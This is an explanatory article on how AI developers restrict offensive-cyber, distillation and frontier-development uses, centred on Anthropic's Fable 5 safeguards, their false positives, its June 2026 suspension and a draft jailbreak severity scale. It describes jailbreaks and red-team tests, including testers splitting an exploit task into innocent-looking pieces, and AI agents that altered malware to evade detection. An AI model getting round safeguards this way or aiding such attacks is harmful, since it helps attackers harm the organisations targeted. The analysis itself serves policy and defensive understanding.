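# Restrictions on using AI for offensive cybersecurity, distillation and frontier model development

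## What capability-based restrictions are and what they are for

A capability-based restriction is a limit that a developer places on the use of an AI model because of what the model can do. One example is a block on writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to break into it. The block depends on how good the model is at writing exploits, so it stops both an intruder and a security engineer who wants to show her employer that a flaw is real. Most rules about AI work differently. A rule against fraud, for example, depends on the user's purpose, so a charity may ask a model for a persuasive letter but a swindler may not, even if the two letters are nearly identical.

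By 2026 such restrictions covered offensive cybersecurity (finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems), distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and frontier model development (work on building the most capable general AI models, a category with no agreed boundaries). *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists all three among the subjects that trigger the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. At launch Anthropic also blocked Fable 5 from answering most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a retrained filter that blocks far fewer harmless requests.

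The usual justification for these limits is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools already available. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic described the danger as giving malicious users help they could not get elsewhere, such as from a search engine, in causing serious harm. Finding a software flaw could help an attacker a great deal if nobody else knows of it, but provides no uplift if every free scanner already detects it. In a later post on the model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic included rival AI models in the comparison, saying it aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. Once competing models have the same skill, a restriction based on uplift therefore protects much less, though it still hinders legitimate users.

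Open-weight models set a minimum for that baseline. Anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour, so an attacker can already do whatever these models can do. The original developer cannot see what people do with such a model or take it back.

Restrictions on dangerous cybersecurity requests can also block legitimate work, because the two often look the same. Much of the field is dual use, meaning that the same skill or information can serve both harmful and legitimate ends. Anthropic gives the example of scanning code for vulnerabilities, which a defender does to repair them and an attacker does to prepare a break-in. The difference is who is doing the work and whether the system's owner has agreed to it. The text of the request seldom settles either point, since a user can claim any job and any permission.

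### The harms

The cybersecurity restriction has the most direct aim, which is to prevent attacks on computer systems. Anthropic says in the launch post that models of Fable 5's class can make such attacks substantially easier and cheaper. It worries about models finding flaws and also about what it calls agentic hacking, in which the model carries out several stages of an attack itself, from scouting the target to moving between machines in a network.

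The harm from distillation comes later, through another model. A company that trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one may acquire some of the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) give this as the reason for restricting the practice, and Anthropic's launch post adds that near-frontier abilities could spread this way. The original developer also loses commercially, because the copier gets some of the benefit of the developer's spending on research and computing power for the price of the queries. OpenAI's stated reason concerns only safety, but its rule covers training material for any model intended as a substitute for its own, even one with strong safeguards. That breadth is easier to explain if OpenAI is also protecting its business. Not everyone accepts the size of the danger. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*,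 Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions.

The restriction on frontier model development rests on the longest chain of reasoning. A strong model could speed up AI research by others, those others might take fewer precautions than the model's developer, and the systems they built might then do damage. The argument fails if any of these steps is wrong. No single request for help with a training run is harmful in the way that a working exploit is. A developer that makes this argument also competes with the people the restriction would slow down.

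### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way of making models smaller. A large model, the teacher, answers many prompts, and a developer trains a smaller one, the student, to answer as the teacher did. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) describes the version that matters most here, which was developed for machine translation. The developer trains the teacher, has it produce an output for every item in the training set, and then trains the student on those outputs as if they were correct.

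In symbols, let x be a prompt and y the teacher's answer to it. The student, like any language model, assigns a probability to every possible answer, written p_student(y|x). Training adjusts the student's parameters so as to maximise

Σ log p_student(y|x),

where the sum runs over all the collected pairs of prompts and teacher answers. If the student at first gives the teacher's answer a probability of 1 in 100, that pair contributes about −4.6 to the sum (using natural logarithms); raise the probability to 1 in 5 and it contributes about −1.6. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum. In practice, then, training pushes the student at every position of every answer towards the token that the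 teacher wrote there.

A developer that owns the teacher can do better than training the student on the teacher's text alone. The teacher computes a probability for every token it might write next, and the owner can train the student to match the whole list. If the teacher gives one word 60 per cent and another 30, its text will usually show only the first, but the student also learns from the full list that the second was reasonable. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls training with access to these probabilities white-box distillation, and training on the text alone black-box distillation. An outsider who reaches the teacher through an API, which lets software send prompts to a model and receive its answers, is normally limited to black-box distillation. Matching token by token also requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens.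 *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that the strongest models usually neither provide their probabilities nor split text the same way as the student.

Copying without the probabilities is less efficient but still possible. *SODA* (2026) describes plain training on the teacher's text as simple and stable, and as the standard starting point for black-box work. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* examines a known weakness of this method in agents that operate websites. The text mixes the teacher's decisions, such as which button to press, with its manner of writing, and a small student has to put effort into learning both. Newer techniques get more out of text alone. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* proposes training a second network to score the teacher's answers above the student's, then training the student to raise the scores of its own answers.

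Many current models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through the problem before answering. A student model trained on these traces can imitate the steps as well as the result, and developers now mostly hide the traces from users. OpenAI's policy separately forbids attempts to extract what it calls protected reasoning.

The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in written testimony that distillation is "not inherently nefarious" and that the major AI companies routinely use it to make lighter versions of their own best models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes the same point, though it also accuses competitors of abusing the method. The dispute is over adversarial distillation, in which copiers distill a model without its developer's permission, usually through disguised accounts.

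### What the usage policies forbid

As the first layer of enforcement, customers accept contract terms and a usage policy, the developer's published rules on how people may use its models.

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in the version that takes effect on 20 November 2026, prohibit destroying, compromising or breaching another's system or property, including through malicious or abusive cyber activity. They also prohibit unsolicited safety testing, whatever the researcher's motives, and circumventing OpenAI's safeguards. Violators may lose access but can appeal. On a help page, OpenAI (2026) describes the new passage about training other models as a clarification of existing restrictions and says that the previous version applies until the new one takes effect.

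Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed. Its current revision takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). The section on computer and network systems, which Anthropic first announced in its *Usage policy update* of August 2025, lists eight kinds of forbidden activity. Six expressly cover only unauthorised activity, such as finding or exploiting vulnerabilities and bypassing security controls. The other two are malicious code and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. The policy exempts security research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, as well as work within an authorised bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Elsewhere, it bans jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to get past its safeguards,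 unless Anthropic has authorised it beforehand. It also bans using several accounts to avoid detection and training an AI model on Claude's outputs without permission.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the shortest of the three. It forbids content that facilitates spam, phishing, malware, or harm to Google's or other people's infrastructure. It also forbids circumventing safety filters, for example by manipulating the model into breaking the rules. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

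The written rules on cyber misuse still mostly follow the fraud model and depend on purpose or permission. The capability-based restrictions are in the technical safeguards, which can be stricter than the policy. For example, a penetration tester, hired by a company to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, complies with Anthropic's policy if she stays within the law and her contract. But Anthropic intends Fable 5's safeguards to block penetration testing. Under the policy, a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

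### The layers behind the policies

A written rule gives a developer grounds to act against people already caught breaking it, but it cannot detect violations and deters only people with something to lose. Developers therefore add further safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach defence in depth, on the view that no single mechanism gives perfect protection.

The next layer is the model itself, which the developer trains to decline dangerous requests. The model processes the whole conversation, so it can respond to context that a list of forbidden words would miss. But it cannot check who the user is, and many jailbreaks exploit this by presenting a forbidden task as an innocent one.

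Developers also use safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block or reroute those they classify as dangerous. A prompt that gets the main model to comply must still get past them. When a classifier flags a request, the developer can have the system refuse it or send it to a less capable model, called a fallback. Fable 5 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the older model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous part of the request.

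Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones (false positives). Users can also trick them with unusual prompts. To reduce misses, Anthropic deliberately has them block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which leads to more false positives. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback. That average includes sessions about things like recipes and spreadsheet formulas, so it is a poor guide to how often security engineers are blocked.

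Account checks give a developer some of the information missing from the text of a request. A developer can ask for identity documents, or offer vetted access, which means fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works this way, and the company's *Service Specific Terms* provide the contractual basis for such programmes. OpenAI's policy allows case-by-case exceptions that apply only to the approved partner and use, under the approved conditions. These checks establish who someone is when they apply, but cannot show what that person, or someone who steals their password, will do afterwards.

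They are also recent and incomplete. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that a privacy policy revised around then lets the company ask consumers for a scan of an identity document or an image of their face. The revision does not apply to business customers, including those who use the API.

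The last layer is monitoring, which looks for patterns over time. Someone who splits an attack into fifty innocuous questions may pass every classifier and still stand out in the logs. For this reason, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability for 30 days, including business customers' data, and says it will not train models on that data. According to its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google combines automated detection with human review. But monitoring often comes too late. By the time an analyst recognises the pattern, an attacker may already have the exploit, or someone copying the model may have the training data, and closing the account does not take either away.

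Penalties range from a warning, through slower service, to a permanent ban. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That total does not distinguish between offences or show how many banned users came back under another name.

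## The cybersecurity requests that Claude Fable 5 blocks

Fable 5 answers many questions about cybersecurity. Anthropic trains its classifiers to sort these requests into four categories, which range from activities that mostly help attackers to routine defensive tasks. It published the scheme in July 2026, when the model returned to service after a suspension of nearly three weeks.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
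|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems; phishing that delivers malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; moving from one compromised machine to others | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
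| Benign use | Secure coding; repairing known flaws; responding to a break-in | Allow |

The fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, may not help with a blocked request either, because Anthropic also blocks prohibited and high-risk requests by default on its Opus and Sonnet models. A penetration tester can therefore be blocked on Fable 5 and again on Opus. The cybersecurity restrictions don't cover some related subjects, such as fraud without malware and cheating in video games, though separate classifiers cover some of these.

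### Attackers, defenders and permission

Anthropic ranks activities mainly by how much they offer an attacker compared with a defender, but also by how much harm they could do. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, has almost no defensive use. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software and moving data out of a network, but it also prohibits help with these because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

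In the high-risk category, the difference between good and bad use is whether the system's owner has given permission. A penetration tester with permission breaks in, gains higher privileges and moves between machines just as an intruder would. The classifiers can't check for that permission, so Anthropic blocks the whole category. Professionals who need these functions have to apply for vetted access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered in three tiers since 6 October 2026.

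Permission matters much less at the two ends of the scale. Nobody needs special clearance to repair their own server, and a company's consent doesn't make ransomware safe to hand out, because the program would work just as well against someone else. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to exploits. An exploit that a tester writes for a consenting client will also work on any other system with the same flaw, and the client's authorisation doesn't cover what the tester, or someone who steals the exploit, does with it later.

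Some benign and prohibited tasks look very similar. Taking malware apart to learn how it works counts as benign, while debugging malware is prohibited. An analyst and a malware author might paste in the same code and ask why it crashes, and the classifier could distinguish them only by the rest of the conversation.

### Finding vulnerabilities

Vulnerability finding is the hardest activity to classify, and Anthropic splits it between two categories. Looking for a flaw is low-risk if other widely available models can find it. Otherwise, Anthropic calls the search high-uplift vulnerability finding, and Fable 5 should block it. Fable 5 should block the automatic generation of exploits in both cases.

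There is a good case for allowing models to search for vulnerabilities, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it. The security community has long held that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic points out that the US government agrees. But attackers also read vulnerability reports, and some build exploits from them or from the patches that software makers publish. A flaw that only one model can find is especially valuable to an attacker, because potential victims are unlikely to have repaired it. Once many models can find the flaw, blocking the search mainly hinders defenders.

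The rule is hard to apply because it depends on facts that the request doesn't contain. A user could write "Check this file for security flaws" whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for ten years. The classifiers also check the model's answers, which helps somewhat, but a classifier would still need an estimate of how hard the flaw is for every competing model to find.

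The answer also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates its draft scale for rating jailbreaks with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. If a model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, an attacker would have gained a great deal. An attacker would gain nothing from the same model finding it today, because every scanner can.

For Fable 5, this makes the rule depend on when other companies release their models. When a competitor releases a model that can find a new class of flaws, searches for those flaws move from high-risk to low-risk, even if the competitor took few precautions. If every developer adopted the rule, the least cautious one would set the limit for all of them. A stricter limit would also be hard to restore, since nobody can recall an open-weight model.

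So far, Anthropic has measured the baseline itself. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify several vulnerabilities, Anthropic tested other models on the same vulnerabilities. It found that many less capable models could identify them too, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Because Anthropic counted its own models, it can also raise the baseline by releasing a new model.

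The result of such a test depends on how much help the testers give, because a model that receives the right file and a hint has an easier task than one searching a whole codebase. Anthropic also had an interest in finding that other models could do the same, since that would make the bypass minor. More generally, showing that other models already have a capability lets Anthropic block less and please more customers. This interest doesn't make its finding wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong. That judgement is about how well the blocks hold, so it doesn't settle how capable the competing models are.

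The rule's wording also doesn't cover flaws that exactly one competing model can find. Anthropic wants to keep attackers from finding the types of flaws that "no other model can identify", and to allow searches for those that many widely available models can find.

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, has a simpler rule. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), anyone may use the model to search for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. It still blocks searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute commercial software. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code of what they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. A classifier can detect which of the two a user has supplied without information about competing models. The division is rough, however, because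 attackers can read open-source code as easily as anyone else, and a researcher who checks a purchased program for flaws may have only the binary.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the old rule had lost much of its purpose by then. One test, based on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, uses about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw in up-to-date software without hints and then gain as much control over the program as it can. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, found a flaw in 80.0 per cent of trials. Opus 5, a less restricted model that Anthropic released after Fable 5, did so in 79.4 per cent, and Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 for vetted users, did so in 78.7 per cent.

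The models differed much more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. In a separate test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 98.0 per cent of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 52.4 per cent. These results support a distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them. They are weaker evidence about the rarest flaws, which the July rule was meant to catch. The OSS-Fuzz test counts any memory-safety crash as a find, so two models can score the same even if only one of them finds the difficult cases.

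### The safety margin

A classifier in effect scores how dangerous each request looks, and the developer decides how high the score must be to trigger a block. Lowering this threshold widens the safety margin.

Catching more harmful requests can mean wrongly blocking many more harmless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Fable 5 receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A looser setting catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests and blocks 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones, so it misses 100 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 4,995 harmless ones. A stricter setting catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and blocks 3 per cent of the harmless ones, so it misses only 10 but wrongly blocks 29,970.

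The stricter setting blocks 90 more harmful requests and 24,975 more harmless ones, or about 278 harmless requests for each harmful one. The stricter setting is worth having if letting one harmful request through does more than 278 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. That could easily be true if the harmful request leads to an attack on a hospital and the harmless one gets a slightly worse answer from Opus 4.8. It is less obvious if most of the harmful requests come from amateurs who would fail anyway, or if the blocks stop defenders from repairing their systems.

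Because harmful requests are rare, a classifier can be accurate by most standards and still be wrong about nearly all the requests it blocks. In the example, about 15 per cent of blocked requests are harmful under the looser setting and about 3 per cent under the stricter one. If just 100 of the million requests were harmful, each additional one caught would mean roughly 2,800 more false positives.

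Anthropic also wants a wide margin because it gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only a little, so they may unlock part of the margin but nothing more harmful. Anthropic says the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 were of this kind.

A developer can also train a better classifier, which takes longer but can reduce false positives without letting more harmful requests through. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter in the summer of 2026, it rewrote the rules that define harmful content, consulted experts, produced new training data and tested the result. Anthropic had launched the model with a broad filter because, it says, waiting for that work would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

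### What the blocks cost defenders

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a launch average of more than 95 per cent of sessions without a fallback. This is Anthropic's main figure for how often the classifiers interrupt users, but it combines cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, with no separate rate for security requests. It also counts sessions, so a session with twenty interruptions counts the same as a session with one. If one session in fifty concerned security, the classifiers could have interrupted every one of those sessions, and more than 95 per cent of all sessions could still have had no fallback.

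The figure also predates a classifier that Anthropic added, before the model returned on 1 July, to close the gap Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Security researchers were already complaining. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, wrote that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, the security veteran Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code triggered the fallback. Anthropic's scheme, published a few weeks later, lists secure coding as benign, so by that standard the fallback was a mistake. A few complaints aren't enough to establish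 how often such mistakes happen.

Suiche suspected that the filter reacts to keywords. Anthropic describes a more elaborate system in the card for Fable 5.1. A probe, a small detector that reads the numbers the model computes while processing text, screens all traffic and sends anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. That model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. Fable 5's filter may have worked somewhat differently at launch. But a system that first selects conversations by topic could easily seem like a keyword filter to users, especially if its second stage tends to block.

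The problem is older than Fable 5. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that earlier Claude models could reject a researcher's simple follow-up message because of something earlier in the conversation, and the researcher then had to restart the session. Tim Becker, one of the critics, argued that real attackers use models they host themselves, in which case the blocks mostly hurt defenders.

Anthropic didn't dispute that legitimate users would be affected. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product management, told Axios at launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". In its launch post, Anthropic describes the safeguards as stricter than ideal, promises fewer false positives over time, and argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal. That argument is reasonable for someone who wanted secure code, which Opus can write, but less so for someone who chose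 Fable 5 because Opus had missed a flaw.

Wide access helps defenders. Chris Boehm, field chief technology officer at the security company Zero Networks, argued in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* that a capability held by only 200 organisations barely helps the industry. In his view, defenders catch up with attackers when everyone can point the model at their own code. At launch, the public could do this only in a limited way with Fable 5, because its safeguards were supposed to block the most valuable searches.

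The September release partly addressed these objections. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic describes the change as 60 per cent fewer false positives, which is a different measure because an intervention can be a correct block. Some blocks disappeared because Anthropic changed the rule on vulnerability finding. The figure therefore doesn't show how much more accurate the classifiers became. Some of the improvement may also have come from reversing the tightening in July.

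Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and searches in binaries still go to Opus models. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber skills, and expects its safeguards to trigger more often than those of Opus 5. Anthropic faced commercial pressure to loosen them. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

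Some evidence suggests that the looser safeguards still stop most serious misuse. They flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's own test set. Trajectory Labs, a testing company under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from the model alone. In ten sessions, however, the testers divided the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 helped with the pieces. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects, but does not cite a test showing, that such a model could do about as well unaided, which would mean that Fable 5.1 added little.

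### The attacks Anthropic found in 2026

Evidence about misuse comes from records of real attacks as well as test results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, two of them in particular detail.

In the first, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including government ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. The group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected its malware, AI agents altered the malware until it evaded detection. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows.

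The other case concerns several criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. AI agents did nearly all the work in one breach of a software company, which exposed data from about 200 of its customers. For roughly three weeks, one attacker also used an AI access key stolen from a victim, which checking the legitimate account holder's identity would not have prevented.

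These cases count against Becker's argument, at least in its strong form. A capable espionage group and experienced criminals used a commercial model even though they could have run their own. Such attackers may switch if commercial models become inconvenient enough, but the safeguards on those models are clearly relevant to them.

They also show that much of the benefit to attackers comes from speed and volume. Anthropic argues that AI's help throughout an attack is a bigger danger than the exploits it writes. Fable 5's high-risk category covers many steps of an attack, such as breaking into a network and moving through it. But a request to organise a large collection of emails looks the same whether or not the emails are stolen, and a rule about rare vulnerabilities doesn't apply to it.

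Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. All the cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company says Fable's safeguards greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, and they may well have deterred attackers. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the months the report covers, and some of the operations may have begun before it existed. The attackers could also get what they wanted from models with narrower safety margins, so they had little reason to try to get past Fable 5's safeguards. And the report includes only the cases that Anthropic detected and considered most notable.

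The attackers used Opus and Sonnet, which blocked prohibited and high-risk requests by default for at least part of the period, and still got a great deal of help before Anthropic stopped them. It is unknown whether Fable 5's wider margin would have stopped the same campaigns earlier. A record of how often these groups tried Fable 5, and how many of their requests its classifiers blocked, would help show whether they were deterred or just not interested.

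## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it withdrew the model worldwide, after the US government imposed export controls in response to a reported jailbreak. The controls lasted 18 days, and users got the model back on 1 July. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of export controls against an AI model. Nobody had agreed beforehand on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, so Anthropic then drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks.

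### From launch to suspension

Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. According to CyberScoop, they tested the models on open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

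After the government learned of the report, officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, an official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic described a more abrupt exchange, in which the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and cited a "national security threat" without further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at about 5.20 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

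The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement therefore covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality, it cut off access for everyone.

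David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the government's side the next day. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that he said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but also said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the directive. So by that evening it had a good idea of what the government wanted fixed.

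On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though that figure doesn't show how well the classifier stops other techniques. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

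Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, report significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government testing. It had commercial reasons to resolve the dispute, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Bove notes, investors would worry that the government could switch its models off.

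### The dispute over how serious it was

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Its later tests on weaker models supported this. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. According to Fortune (2026), she considered the bypass easy but argued that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said that Anthropic wasn't paying her and that she had seen "the model working as intended" for defence. She and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls. According to CyberScoop, the signatories called models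 of this class "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" compared with other frontier models.

These objections are persuasive about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but they are weaker evidence about what else the same technique could have unlocked, because a test on easy vulnerabilities can't reveal an advantage on hard ones. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed an experiment using real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would attack the code through Fable 5 with the reported technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better, the bypass gave no uplift. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes in its redeployment post cover only the vulnerabilities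 in the report.

The government published no technical evidence for its view. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the directive rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the same centre found both the original safeguards and the new ones extraordinarily strong, although the centre may have reached that view after the directive, and strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

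Some critics suspected other motives. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real reason for the action.

### When to withdraw a model

Anthropic also objected, more broadly, that no developer could meet the standard the government had applied. It suspects that no one can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a single narrow bypass were enough for a recall, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models.

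Later tests support the premise. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. But withstanding one test doesn't guarantee that a model will resist other jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful requests, got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

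But according to Sacks, the government had offered Anthropic the option of fixing the problem. A rule that developers must fix a known bypass within a reasonable time would not stop every release, though it would need to define "reasonable". Ninety minutes is too short to train and test a classifier. Anthropic had a fix by the end of the month, but it produced more false positives.

A sensible threshold would also depend on the model's capabilities. A weak model with poor safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong one with a small gap in its safeguards, so the government could have had grounds to act against Fable 5 but not against models that were easier to jailbreak. It would still have to weigh the harm of withdrawing the model. Anthropic said the recall affected hundreds of millions of people, and defenders also lost Mythos 5, even though the reported bypass concerned only Fable 5's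 safeguards.

Export controls also did not fit the problem well. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, and the directive would not have stopped one if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the directive was lawful. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology, and a Fable 5 user sees the model's answers, not its parameters. The government might reply that someone could copy the model by distilling those answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

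### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak receives points on four axes:

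| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One technique that works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Little skill with language models, few attempts |
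| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public or might as well be |

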